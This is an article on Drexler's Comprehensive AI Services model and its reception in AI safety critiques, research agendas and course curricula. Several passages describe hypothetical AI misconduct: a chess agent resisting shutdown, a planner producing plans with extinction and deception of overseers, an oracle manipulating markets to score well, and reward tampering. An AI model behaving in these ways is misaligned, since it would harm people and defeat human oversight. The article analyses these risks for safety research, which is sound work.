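# Eric Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services in AI safety courses and research agendas

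## The 2019 report and the first arguments over it

Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) is a model of how artificial intelligence could come to outperform people at every task without any one machine that pursues goals of its own. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, set it out in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report of some 210 pages from the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford. In the model, general ability belongs to a large collection of AI services. Each does a limited job, and some of them build new services when a new job comes up. The report has since found a place, sometimes a small one, in surveys of AI safety, research agendas and course reading lists. (The Center for AI Safety, an unrelated organisation, uses the same abbreviation.)

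### Bostrom's agent

Drexler wrote the text between 2016 and 2018 as a series of Google Docs, largely in response to discussions among AI safety researchers. In several sections he answers *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. As Drexler presents it, the book's central scenario involves a machine with artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to do roughly the full range of human cognitive tasks. The machine is an agent, meaning it chooses actions to achieve a goal. It is also good at AI research, so it improves itself, and each improved version makes further improvements until the result is a superintelligence far beyond people in nearly every field.

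Two of Bostrom's theses make this scenario alarming. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent machine may not have goals that people would approve of. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means: their own survival, protection of their goals from change, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's example of a machine whose only goal is to play the best possible chess. The machine could serve that goal by turning every resource within reach into chess-playing machinery. It would also have a reason to stop people from switching it off.

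Drexler accepts both theses but disputes how widely the second applies. Bostrom applied it to a wide range of final goals, but not all, and had in mind goals that concern the future. But some goals are completed quickly. Google's translation system has no goal beyond translating the current sentence, and a more intelligent version would have no larger one. If any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, it can be combined with a small, finite one, and a system with such a goal would only waste effort by seizing resources.

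### From automated research to comprehensive services

Drexler defines an AI service as a system that delivers a bounded result for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. His argument that services could add up to general intelligence begins with research and development. If AI can in time automate any human task, it can also automate, one by one, the tasks involved in building AI systems, such as designing training algorithms, searching for network architectures, writing benchmarks and testing the results. By 2017 researchers had used machine learning to find better network designs and training rules, though people still had to define the search space.

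Each newly automated task speeds up work on the others, so progress could become very fast. Drexler calls this recursive improvement, and stresses that it comes from many separate tools each making some other tool a little better, not from a single system rewriting itself.

The same tools can make products for everyone else. Drexler's list of development services includes systems that interpret a request, ask for clarification, suggest a design, build and test it, and monitor it in use. When a customer wants a job done and no service exists for it, these services produce one. He therefore calls the collection comprehensive, and he equates the "C" in CAIS with the "G" in AGI. The product need not contain the services that made it. Developers can train a system, release a fixed version, gather experience from thousands of copies (his example is self-driving cars) and train the next version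 centrally.

The world Drexler describes can include agents as products, such as self-driving cars. A sufficiently capable set of services could even build the self-improving AGI of Bostrom's scenario. Drexler argues only that neither fast progress nor general ability requires such an agent.

Drexler's main example is language translation. The task ends once the system has turned one text into another. An excellent translator would need to know a great deal about psychology, history, chemistry and engineering, since people write about all of them. But optimising it for quality and efficiency pushes it to use all its computation on the sentence and none on plans for the outside world. Developing translators is also a bounded task. So a system can have superhuman knowledge and still pose little danger of the kind Bostrom described. Translation is a favourable case, though, because the result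 is only a text that means the same as another text. Drexler leaves open how many other tasks are like it.

### Why a system of services is not one agent

In the report's sixth section, Drexler addresses the objection that a collection of services that can do anything would be a superintelligent agent under another name. He begins with John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem that an agent whose choices meet certain consistency conditions behaves as if it assigned each possible outcome x a number u(x), its utility, and chose the action with the highest expected utility. Expected utility is the sum of p(x)·u(x) over all outcomes, where p(x) is the probability of x. In informal discussions, people had inferred from this theorem that any system of highly capable, rational parts would act as a single utility maximiser.

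The theorem is very easy to satisfy. An agent that does nothing satisfies it, and so does an agent that acts only once, because its single choice has no other choice to be inconsistent with. A translator that maps one string of text to another can also satisfy it, at any level of intelligence, without having preferences about the state of the world next year.

A group of rational agents is also not necessarily a rational agent itself. There is no standard method for adding up the utilities of different agents, and in game theory rational agents can reach an outcome that all of them like less than some available alternative. Services can also be designed to work against each other, with one proposing a plan and another looking for its flaws. A client can consult the critic without consulting the proposer, but modeling the two as a single agent assumes that this is impossible.

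This shows that a system of services need not act as one agent, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular system won't. Drexler says that people could assemble services into a unitary agent, and that agent-like behaviour could emerge by accident, much as evolution produced powerful agents from simpler creatures.

### The value of agents and the risks of services

In the report's twelfth section, "AGI agents offer no compelling value", Drexler considers two reasons for thinking that people will unavoidably build the dangerous kind of agent. The first is that self-improving AI would almost inevitably produce such agents. He answers that automated research improves the technology without them. The second is that they would be too useful to resist. He answers that people value AI for what it does, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or proving a theorem, and that services could do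 all of it. A system made of separate parts would also let engineers test each part, compare rival versions and use some systems to check others.

The section's title is stronger than its conclusion. Drexler concedes near the end that many people want to build AGI for its own sake, and that someone probably will unless others actively prevent it. He also sees no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents. He argues that highly capable services would come first and would leave less to gain from building an agent.

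AI services would bring dangers of their own, which Drexler discusses in the fourteenth section. They could help people build dangerous agents or empower those who intend harm. They could disrupt jobs, privacy and military security without any malice, and they could please people while harming them, as addictive games already do. Interacting services might develop risky behaviour that nobody designed. Elsewhere, Drexler imagines a learning system with internet access and the task of maximising the flow of money into certain accounts. It could bet on a fall in share prices and then crash a power grid. The services model doesn't rule out such a system, but Drexler hopes other services would help detect and contain it.

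### Shah's summary

The report is hard to read from end to end. Drexler describes its sections as loosely coupled, says he made only a modest effort to make the terminology consistent, and designed the headings for skimming. Much of it assumes that the reader knows the arguments about AGI from 2016 to 2018. The drafts had circulated semi-privately, so many people first encountered the ideas in January 2019. Almost at once, Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student in AI, condensed the model into a few pages in a post also titled *Reframing Superintelligence* (Shah 2019). He wrote it for LessWrong, a forum where AI safety researchers argue in public. Shah called the report "gargantuan" and concentrated on its early chapters, which he considered the most important for the core model.

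Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum, promoted the post to its curated selection and called it the best summary and commentary then available. There seems to be no count of how many people read the post instead of the report, but the main arguments and some of Drexler's answers appeared in its comments, and a later course listed it as optional reading. Shah has said he read the report three or four times because he had so much trouble understanding it.

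Shah also raised two objections in the summary. He thought that Drexler had not addressed systems that keep learning or planning after training. He also doubted that structured collections of services would keep their lead. In image recognition and language processing, systems trained end to end, from raw input to final output, had beaten systems that engineers assembled from separate parts. Shah argued that services might well arrive first but then lose to a single AGI agent at most tasks once someone could build one.

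### Ngo's dilemma

On 12 January 2019, after months of conversations with Drexler, the AI researcher Richard Ngo published a longer critique, *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (Ngo 2019). He agreed with much of Drexler's argument and expected AI services to replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before any single system could do nearly everything better than humans. But he objected that services become harder to make safe as they become more powerful, and that keeping them weaker makes it harder to combine them into something that can compete with a unified agent.

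Discussing weak services, Ngo used writing his own post as an example. He had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, built from conversations and background knowledge, and he revised it as he wrote. He could not see how one service would hold that understanding while another wrote the essay. He objected only to modules whose roles people must specify or at least understand, because learned structures tend to outperform the ones people design. If a service need not have a known task, he argued, the idea becomes meaningless, because each lobe of the human brain would count as a service and the combination would be dangerous in all the usual ways.

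When services are powerful, the risk shifts to whatever directs them. An unfamiliar, complicated task requires an overseer to choose and combine the other services, which takes broad knowledge, planning skill and perhaps a very long working period. Ngo also described a chief executive who can no longer improve on an AI's strategic advice. The company then has no reason to keep the executive, and may give the whole system an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agreed this was dangerous and thought it more relevant than other threat models (accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe).

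The report contains a partial answer. Drexler argues that an AI able to make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and that strategic decisions are seldom too urgent for a person to choose among them. He expects senior people to keep their authority. This is plausible for those who already hold power and want to keep it, but it is a weaker answer to Ngo's case, where a rival firm gains by leaving the human out. The dilemma also doesn't apply to every service, since a superb translator is powerful but has a bounded task. Ngo's worry about powerful services applies most to those that plan or direct other services, and a comprehensive system needs some of those.

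Drexler replied to Shah by email about whether services could compete with AGI agents, and Shah posted edited excerpts with permission. Drexler thought the belief that AGI agents would be more flexible and efficient rested on an "illusion of simplicity". He argued that an agent that knows organic synthesis, celestial mechanics and ancient Greek must contain some mechanism that connects them, and that hiding this mechanism inside an opaque system doesn't make it simpler or better. Services could use the same mechanism and exchange information in learned numerical codes, and developers could jointly train services that often work together. Subjects this far apart would have few direct links in any case. Drexler also saw little reason to train a general system end to end on all its tasks at once. He added that optimising a system for a task usually constrains its behaviour, whereas many people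 in the field had come to see flexible optimisation as the problem itself.

Shah agreed that structured systems would cope better with unfamiliar conditions. He still expected that on any particular task, an opaque, well-integrated system would outperform them, given enough computing power, data and model size. The more tightly engineers integrated their services, the harder it was to tell what information each one had or what it was doing. This is Ngo's dilemma again. Drexler's services can match the integration of a unified agent, but only by losing some of the transparency that made them attractive.

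Two years later Shah described a moving boundary between structured and integrated systems. At any time, structured systems perform the most complex tasks that AI can manage. Integrated systems later take over those tasks, while people find even harder ones for structured systems. On this account, Drexler and his critics could both be right at the same time, about different tasks. Drexler returned to his predictions in 2023, after large language models had arrived.

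### A plan maker and a plan executor

The most instructive exchange below the summary was about defence. Drexler suggests in the report that a world with superintelligent services could prepare its security before anyone builds a hostile AGI agent. Wei Dai, a computer engineer and frequent contributor to the forum, asked where the time to prepare would come from, since someone could connect the services into an AGI as soon as they existed. Shah replied that connecting bounded services in a straightforward way would not produce anything that optimised for the long term, and gave an example.

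Any long task can be divided between two services. The plan maker works on a plan for an hour, delivers it and stops. The plan executor takes the unfinished plan, carries out the next step and stops. Each qualifies as a service because its job is bounded, and together they are generally intelligent. Shah first claimed that the pair would still have no convergent instrumental subgoals, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown.

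Wei Dai saw no reason to believe this. Suppose someone asks the plan maker for a plan to cure cancer. It finishes within its one-hour limit and returns a plan that involves human extinction and includes steps for deceiving anyone who might interfere. The executor then performs the plan one step at a time. Neither service has exceeded its time limit, but the plan still contains the subgoals, because limiting how long a service thinks doesn't limit what it can put in a plan. A person who read the plan could reject it, but Wei Dai had in mind someone in a hurry, who removes whatever makes the plans readable and optimises them for direct use by machines.

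Shah conceded that he had "definitely said the wrong thing". He now said that the dangerous subgoals were "one level up", in the plan and not in the service that wrote it. This seemed to him a different and easier problem, though he could not fully explain why. He argued that the subgoals appear only if someone tells the planner to maximise an outcome, and that it should be easier to ask a planner for something it will interpret pragmatically instead of literally. He added that a plan is easier to inspect than the inside of an agent, so people could find and correct its faults. If the checks were easy enough, they might become standard practice, and a developer would gain little by removing them.

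After this concession, the example no longer shows that boundedness keeps the pair safe, because safety now depends on somebody inspecting the plan. Wei Dai had similarly argued that if the services are safe because their designers made them corrigible (accepting of human correction), then corrigibility matters much more than the fact that they are services. Shah agreed that this was an important crux and that Drexler's arguments were not strong enough to convince everyone.

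In the report's twenty-eighth section, Drexler doubts that developers would ever treat cancer research as one task for one system. He divides it into experiments, biological modelling, project management, the allocation of money and clinical care, with doctors, patients and regulators overseeing the parts where law and ethics already require oversight. Another commenter, Peter McCluskey, drew on this passage to argue that Drexler would consider "cure cancer" too broad a goal to give to software. After rereading, McCluskey instead took Drexler to mean that senior decision-makers would have planning services capable of producing dangerous plans, and would restrict access to them. This assumes that responsible organisations develop such services well before everyone else, which McCluskey thought plausible but among the weakest parts of the analysis.

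One of Drexler's technical proposals does help with deception. An adviser scored on results has a reason to manipulate its client, because good advice achieves nothing if the client ignores it. Developers could instead score the adviser on the result expected if the client follows the advice. The score would then not depend on how likely the client is to accept the advice, so manipulation couldn't raise it. This removes a motive for misleading the person who asked for the cancer plan, but it doesn't prevent harmful steps within the plan. Drexler acknowledges that protection against those must come from the quality of the options and of their assessment.

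### A forecast or a research agenda

Ngo also argued that the model should change safety research less than Drexler wanted. Even if services came first, he thought people would eventually build unified agents with open-ended goals, and global coordination was unlikely to stop them. He judged those agents much more likely than services to cause an existential catastrophe, and it is generally easier to reduce a large risk than a small one. As an illustration, cutting a 50 per cent risk by a tenth removes five percentage points, while cutting a 5 per cent risk by nine-tenths removes only four and a half. Ngo allowed that the conclusion fails if work on services is much more tractable, and he was less confident in this part of his case than in the rest.

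He credited CAIS with making people specify which tasks they expect advanced AI to perform. He thought its forecast suited the early steps towards AGI better than the later period that worried him most, when the word "service" might no longer have a definite meaning. He found the model most valuable as a research agenda for studying systems built from modular, bounded parts and learning when they are safer or more dangerous than the alternatives. Drexler had asked for much the same research, including work on the conditions under which structured systems develop harmful behaviour, but he had also asked that CAIS carry substantial and "arguably predominant" weight in thinking about AI safety and strategy.

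## How research overviews and agendas took up the model, 2018 to 2020

Drexler's idea appeared in the research literature about eight months before his report. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), of the Australian National University, gave it a paragraph in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, written as an up-to-date guide for newcomers. They drew on a private communication from Drexler in 2017 and reported his argument that automated AI research could become superhumanly intelligent without containing an agent, which might avoid some of the safety problems of goal-driven systems that make long-term plans.

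The paragraph comes under the heading "Alternate Views", at the end of a section on how to think about AGI. Drexler's view is an alternative to the section's opening definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Under that definition, an automated research process counts as intelligent only if someone can describe it as an agent. Everitt and colleagues then discuss a possible intelligence explosion, again starting from an AGI that improves itself because doing so serves its goals.

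They offered two replies to Drexler. The first, from Bostrom and the writer Gwern Branwen, is that incentives might lead people to build an agent even if a safe tool were possible. A specialised tool becomes more useful as people give it more tasks, so they will want to widen its abilities, and rivalry between developers makes restraint harder. The second reply is that a system of tools could acquire the properties of an agent even though each component remained a specialised tool.

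In his report, Drexler answers the argument about incentives by claiming that agents would add little of value. His answer to the other reply, that agents could emerge without anyone wanting one, is weaker. Everitt and colleagues mentioned this possibility in one sentence and didn't explain how it would happen, but Drexler later conceded that agent-like behaviour could emerge by accident.

### Drawing an agent

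By 2019 Everitt was at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), written there, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues compared what they considered the most promising proposals for safe AGI by drawing a diagram of each. One was CAIS, which Drexler had published that year. Others included reward modelling, in which an agent learns from human feedback what to aim for, and debate, in which two systems argue in front of a human judge.

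A causal influence diagram is a graph of variables connected by arrows. Decision nodes, drawn as squares, represent what an agent chooses. Utility nodes, drawn as diamonds, represent what the agent tries to maximise, and an agent with several utility nodes maximises their sum. Most arrows mean that one variable causally influences another, but a dotted arrow into a decision node is an information link, which means that the agent knows the first variable's value when it makes the decision. The agent can use only the information that these links provide.

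The basic example is a single reinforcement learning agent, which acts to obtain rewards, in an environment whose rules it knows. A dotted arrow, called an information link, runs from the starting state, S₁, to the agent's first action, A₁. Solid arrows run from S₁ and A₁ to the next state, S₂, because both affect it. The function T(S₁, A₁) gives the probability of each possible next state. A solid arrow also runs from each state to its reward, so S₁ determines R₁ and S₂ determines R₂, possibly with some randomness. The pattern repeats for any number of steps. The agent needs no information links from earlier states, because the current state contains everything relevant to the future. If the agent didn't know the rules, past states and rewards would be useful evidence and would need links too.

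The arrows show what the agent has a reason to influence. A₁ cannot change R₁, but it can change S₂ and therefore R₂. If the reward function is part of the world, for example because a physical device computes the reward, the diagram needs a node for the function at each step, and the agent's actions can influence it. The agent can then also get more reward by tampering with the function instead of improving the state of the world.

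### Drawing a collection of services

Everitt and colleagues group CAIS with question-answering systems in the second half of the paper. Question-answering systems have some safety advantages over the reinforcement learning agent because they don't act directly on the world or plan for the long term. Such a system's decision is the answer it gives, and its utility usually depends on whether that answer is correct.

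Even a system that only answers questions can acquire an incentive to affect the world. Suppose it predicts that a company's shares will be worthless in a week. If investors trust the system enough, the prediction may bankrupt the company, and the system then gets a perfect score for accuracy. The diagram shows this as a path from the answer to the state of the world to the system's utility. One remedy is a counterfactual oracle, which is scored on what would have happened if nobody had read the answer, so the answer's real effects don't influence the score.

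In the CAIS diagram, each service has its own decision node and utility node, and one service's output can become another's input. Everitt and colleagues give the example of one service that provides a model of the world, another that plans and a third that makes decisions.

A diagram of that example might show the first service choosing a description of the world. A solid arrow would connect the description to that service's utility, and a dotted arrow would connect it to the planner's decision, because the planner can read it. The planner would choose a plan, with a solid arrow to its own utility and a dotted arrow to the decision-maker, which would choose an action and have its own utility. The diagram would have no utility node for the three services as a group.

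The paper discusses CAIS only briefly and doesn't analyse the services' incentives, but its method for the share-price example also applies here. If the first service's utility depends only on the accuracy of its description, it gains nothing by manipulating the planner. But if its utility depends on how well the final action turns out, there is a path from its description to its utility through the other two services, which gives it a reason to influence them. Separate utility nodes therefore don't guarantee separate interests, and much depends on how developers score each service. Drexler proposes scoring an adviser on the result expected if the client follows the advice. This is similar to the counterfactual oracle because it removes the path through the client's reaction.

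The simple model also leaves out services that develop and train other services, though Everitt and colleagues note that the general framework allows them. For two other proposals, they leave out repeated rounds of training because these complicate the diagram without adding much insight. A similar omission is harder to justify for CAIS, because the ability to create new services is what makes the collection comprehensive.

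They acknowledge a more basic limitation of the method, which is that it requires them to treat systems as agents. They think this is reasonable whenever it predicts a system's behaviour well, even if nothing inside the system corresponds to a utility. For example, a system that has finished training may receive no more rewards but still act as if it were pursuing them. The same reasoning works for an individual service. But although one can view CAIS as a collection of agents, they write, "the overall system does not naturally fit into this view".

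This agrees with Drexler's claim that a collection of services need not be one agent. It only weakly supports his claim that such a collection would be safer, because a method built to represent agents will fit any other kind of system badly, whether safe or dangerous. Shah's plan maker and plan executor illustrate the problem. Suppose the plan maker's utility depends on how promising its plan looks, and the executor's depends on completing the next step. In the diagram, the plan maker then has no reason to interfere with the world, and the executor has no reason to look beyond its current step. Yet the plan could still include deception or the seizure of resources, as Wei Dai had objected, and the diagram wouldn't show this because it represents the plan as a single variable.

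### Services as a response to uncontrollable AI

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, recommended the model as a direction for research. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues that people cannot permanently control a superintelligence and that no safe design for one exists. He places the burden of proof on those who think the problem has a solution. He argues that narrow systems have a finite range of choices, so developers can at least in theory guard against every mistake, whereas an AGI can fail in infinitely many ways.

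In his conclusions, Yampolskiy therefore suggests investigating "hybrid approaches" that use many powerful but narrow systems instead of one all-powerful system, and he gives CAIS as the example. Each service would be easier to control, though the services together might act as an AGI. He hopes to trade some general ability for safety while keeping superhuman performance in certain fields. People might also keep partial control and at least one important job, as general thinkers.

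Drexler's proposal does not require giving up general ability, whereas Yampolskiy would presumably leave some of the general thinking to people. Yampolskiy's version is easier to defend as a way of keeping control, but it gives up the comprehensiveness Drexler argued for. If the services did act together as an AGI, Yampolskiy's argument about infinitely many failures would seem to apply to the combination.

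Two other claims in the paper make the suggestion harder to accept. Yampolskiy says that several AIs are harder to make safe than one, though he is discussing a world with several superintelligences and might not apply this to narrow services. He also expects competition to favor less restricted designs in the long run, which would put the services he considers safer at a disadvantage. Shah similarly objects that an integrated agent would eventually outperform services.

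### Conflict between people who have services

Ngo had found CAIS most valuable as a research agenda. Jesse Clifton, of the Center on Long-Term Risk, treated it as one of the futures that an agenda should cover. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Clifton asks how to prevent disastrous conflict involving transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Such AI could take the form of Bostrom's unified agents or Drexler's services. With Drexler's services, as Clifton describes them, people have the help of many powerful tools, each for a particular domain.

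The distinction matters because most long-term safety research had concentrated on agents, while people who use narrow tools can also fail to cooperate. Clifton explains these failures with games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets −1, and if both defect, each gets −2. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −3. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect, although both would prefer mutual cooperation. An arms race can have this structure. Replacing agents with services doesn't change the payoffs, so two governments with perfectly obedient planning services could still end up in an arms race.

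Services could also help prevent conflict. Clifton takes an example from the political scientist Robert Powell in which two countries dispute a territory worth d to each. If they fight, the first wins with probability p and each loses c, so the first country can expect pd − c from the war and the second (1 − p)d − c. If both trust a simulator to estimate p, they could instead award the territory by a lottery with the same odds, and each would avoid losing c. The simulator could be an AI service in Drexler's sense, since it delivers one forecast and stops, but it cannot make the loser honour the result. Clifton considers the difficulty of making credible commitments one of the two most plausible explanations for war between rational opponents, along with private information that each side has a reason to misrepresent.

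Clifton returns to CAIS in a section of the agenda on systems that keep a human in the loop. Human responses in these systems help determine whether a dispute ends in cooperation or conflict, so Clifton wants more experiments on how people bargain with machines. People often reject an unfair division of money even when rejecting it leaves them worse off, and they might judge a machine's threats or promises differently from a person's. Drexler had treated human choice among the options that services propose as a safeguard, but Clifton also treats it as a possible cause of conflict. CAIS is still a small part of the agenda, much of which concerns agent-like systems.

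### Governance of an AI ecology

Allan Dafoe, who led work on AI governance at the Future of Humanity Institute, wrote on either side of the publication of Drexler's report. Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, set out a research agenda in August 2018, five months before the report appeared. Dafoe thanks nearly forty people, including Bostrom, but not Drexler. The agenda does refer readers to the *AGI Safety Literature Review*, which described Drexler's view. It also defines advanced AI without requiring a single general system, and only one of its four main sources of catastrophic risk is superhuman AI with the wrong values. The others are lasting totalitarian rule, war between great powers and competition that gradually destroys what people value. (Parts of this agenda and of Clifton's later became course material: a narrator recorded sections of Dafoe's for AGI Safety Fundamentals, and BlueDot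 Narrated's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* is an audio version of Clifton's opening sections.)

Two years later, Dafoe's essay *AI governance: Opportunity and theory of impact* (2020) mentions Drexler by name. It contrasts a "superintelligence perspective", which concerns an agent far more capable than people, with an "AI ecology perspective", which concerns a large and varied population of AI systems, some like agents and others more like services or corporations. Dafoe's two examples of an ecology are CAIS and the economist Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, about a world where machine agents have displaced biological humans from the economy.

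Dafoe uses this contrast to argue for a broader range of research. If the main danger is a superintelligent agent that may emerge soon, it makes sense to concentrate on AI safety and on the few groups most likely to build such an agent. Viewing AI as an ecology draws more attention to structural risks, which come from how a technology changes society rather than from one person's malice or carelessness. Dafoe compares AI to the combustion engine, which contributed to urban sprawl, new forms of warfare and climate change. It is hard to blame any one person or group for these effects, or to find one decision that would have prevented them. Governing AI would therefore require work on economics, international politics and existing institutions as well as on AI laboratories.

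The essay has only one sentence on Drexler, and its argument doesn't depend on his forecast. Dafoe thinks a third perspective, in which AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, shows structural risks even more clearly. Some readers already knew Drexler's model well. One commenter on the essay refers to "a CAIS world with structural risks" without explaining the abbreviation, which Dafoe hadn't used.

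### An agenda that omits the model

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Andrew Critch of the University of California, Berkeley, and David Krueger of Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, examine twenty-nine research directions that might help humanity survive advanced AI. They cover many of the same topics as Drexler, but his report isn't in their bibliography or among the five earlier agendas they compare with their own.

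Critch and Krueger share Drexler's doubts about starting from a superintelligent agent. They define an AI system as any collection of one or more automated decision-making units, which may cooperate, compete or do neither. They avoid the concept of superintelligence because Bostrom's argument that a superintelligence would be unstoppable seems to assume something close to a rational agent. They introduce instead the concept of "prepotent" AI, which would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has and which people could not stop. Such a system wouldn't have to be generally intelligent, just as a virus can kill an animal without being smarter than it.

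An AI system could become prepotent by doing research and engineering better than the world's leading experts combined. Drexler's research services could do this together, and they would count as one AI system under Critch and Krueger's definition. A system can be prepotent without a central agent, though Drexler found some reassurance in the absence of one. Critch and Krueger also warn that many systems interacting with each other and with people could cause a catastrophe. They expect any useful way of delegating work to one AI to spread quickly, producing many similar systems, so research on one person and one machine would not be enough.

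Critch and Krueger probably knew of Drexler's model. Critch thanks Shah for at least three hours of conversation about existential risk from AI, and the acknowledgements also list Ngo for editorial feedback.

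## The report on course reading lists, 2021 to 2026

Several surviving versions of the reading list for AGI Safety Fundamentals show how one influential course used Drexler's model. The course began at EA Cambridge, a local group in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. The group had been discussing one paper or blog post at a time. Regular members had large gaps in their knowledge, and newcomers with no background tended to drop out. In November 2020 Richard Ngo, who had published his critique of Drexler's model less than two years earlier, offered to compile a curriculum.

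Ten leaders of local AI safety groups signed up to try the first round of the course in early 2021. The next round, that summer, had 168 participants and 28 facilitators. Each week for seven weeks, participants spent about two hours on the readings and then discussed them online in groups of about five. Later rounds had eight weeks of readings, including an optional introduction to machine learning.

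The course became a common starting point. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, now directs readers of Jan Leike's older *AI safety syllabus* to the course's curricula for more recent material. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, assumed in its winter 2023–24 strategy reading list that scholars had already completed the alignment course. By then the course was run by BlueDot, which grew out of EA Cambridge, according to a course summary, *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*.

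Everyone on the course was expected to do the core readings, while the optional ones were for people with more time or interest. In the summer 2021 feedback survey, participants reported spending an average of 4.8 hours a week on the course, a little over an hour more than the core readings and discussion required, so some may have done optional readings too. But only 83 people completed the survey, and they were probably among the keener participants.

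### Three versions of the curriculum

An undated *Technical AI Safety Reading List*, which an unnamed person or group adapted from the Cambridge syllabus, is the clearest evidence that the course once included Drexler's model. Shah's summary of Drexler's report is one of six optional readings for the first week, which covers what AGI is and how people might achieve it. The report itself isn't on the list. Bostrom's paper "The Superintelligent Will", which presents the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses, is required reading in the second week.

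The adapter may have changed the original. Two consecutive weeks on threat models have the same introductory question and the same exercises, as if someone had split one week in two. But the adapted list seems to follow an earlier version of the Cambridge course, because it still requires the essay "Will humans build goal-directed agents?" When Ngo announced a revised curriculum in October 2021, a past participant noticed that he had made that essay optional. Shah's summary probably came from the earlier version too.

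| Version | Drexler's model | Bostrom | Ngo on superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Technical AI Safety Reading List*, from an early syllabus | Shah's summary, optional | "The Superintelligent Will", required | First half of the section, required |
| Readings announced for early 2022 | Not among the core readings | *Superintelligence*, chapter 7, core | Opening parts of the section, core |
| Archived late-2022 edition | Neither the report nor the summary, core or optional | *Superintelligence*, chapter 7, core | Whole section, core |

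Bostrom's argument was therefore required reading in all three versions, and Drexler's model was optional at most. In the earliest list, Shah's summary came in the week on the nature of AGI and Bostrom's paper a week later, with the readings on goals, so even that list didn't present the two views as sides of a debate. Someone who did only the required reading would have learned why agents with many different goals might seek power, but not Drexler's argument that a system with a small, finite goal would gain nothing from it.

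The required readings for the first week also favoured Drexler's critics. All three versions include "The Bitter Lesson", an essay by the AI pioneer Rich Sutton. He argues that, over decades of research, general methods that can use more computing power have beaten methods that relied more on human design. Shah had made a similar objection to CAIS. Sutton's lesson is a good argument against services that engineers design by hand, but a weaker one against services in general, because Drexler allowed developers to train them jointly.

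Ngo doesn't seem to have explained why the summary disappeared. Some participants in summer 2021 had found the readings too philosophical and wanted more about current machine learning, and Ngo's late-2022 edition had more of it. The first week now included an essay on how machine learning systems develop new abilities as they grow, and the second included experiments in which agents learned the wrong goals. A summary of a 2019 forecast would have been easy to cut. Ngo, who chose the readings, had also criticized the model, but he had probably included the summary in the first place.

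### Drexler in one sentence

The required reading still mentioned Drexler, but only in one sentence of Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), a report that argues from basic premises that there is reason to worry about AGI. All three versions of the curriculum assign the part of its superintelligence section that contains this sentence.

Ngo starts with the definition of intelligence as the ability to do well on a broad range of cognitive tasks. He separates knowing how to do a task from being motivated to do it, and discusses only the first in this section. He then contrasts two approaches to building intelligent systems. In the task-based approach, developers optimise a system for each task it will perform. Ngo compares this to electricity, a powerful and general technology that people still have to adapt to each use. The systems that learned to play Go and StarCraft are examples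 of the task-based approach, because they could do well only at tasks they had a lot of experience with.

In the generalisation-based approach, a system can understand a new task with little or no training on it because it has learned useful skills elsewhere. Ngo's example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI trained to predict the next word in a text. After that training, GPT-2 achieved the best results of its time on several other language tasks without training specific to them. People similarly use skills they gained from evolution and childhood, such as abstraction and communication, in jobs that neither prepared them for directly.

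Ngo regards the two approaches as ends of a spectrum, since the boundary between tasks is partly arbitrary. For example, AlphaZero, a game-playing system, trained against itself but could also beat people, who play in different styles. One could call this a single task or a small generalisation from one task to another.

Ngo presents Drexler as a supporter of the task-based approach who argues that it will scale up to superhuman performance on a range of complex tasks. Ngo adds in brackets that he is sceptical, but he expects the approach to go far where data is plentiful. He is confident that it will produce superhuman self-driving cars well before the other approach does, and thinks it may automate most of the work in medicine, law and mathematics.

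Ngo's doubts concern jobs such as running a company. A chief executive sets strategy, hires people and writes speeches, and each task depends on the company's culture, its competitors and how the world will change over decades. Developers could hardly simulate all of this. Real chief executives could not provide enough training data either, because reinforcement learning often needs billions of steps even for much simpler tasks. He concludes that a superhuman chief executive is more likely to come from a system that has learned general skills on other tasks with more data. For example, it might learn to follow instructions in a simulated world and then adapt quickly to the real one.

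Ngo does allow that "a herculean research and engineering effort", with help from other task-based AIs, might train a system for the job directly. This comes close to Drexler's model, in which some services build others, so that such efforts take much less work. Ngo and Drexler then disagree about whether developers could do this before they had systems that generalise well. A participant couldn't have worked this out from Ngo's sentence, because it doesn't mention services that develop other services.

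The sentence also leaves out Drexler's views on agents. GPT-2's success is evidence that one system can learn many tasks, but it doesn't show that a more capable system would pursue goals in the world. Drexler imagines a translation system that has very broad knowledge but only translates. Ngo doesn't claim otherwise, and he discusses motivation in his next section, "Goals and agency". Half of that section was optional in the adapted list, and the section wasn't among the core readings in either 2022 version.

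One participant's blog shows how little of Drexler's model a reader could learn this way. In *Artificial General Intelligence Safety Fundamentals Notes*, the participant attributes to Drexler the view that the generalisation-based approach will develop out of task-based ones, then writes that superintelligence will come from meta-learning, in which systems learn how to learn. Ngo mentions meta-learning as a field with aims similar to those of the generalisation-based approach, which he contrasts with Drexler's. These are one person's study notes, so they are weak evidence of how others understood the passage.

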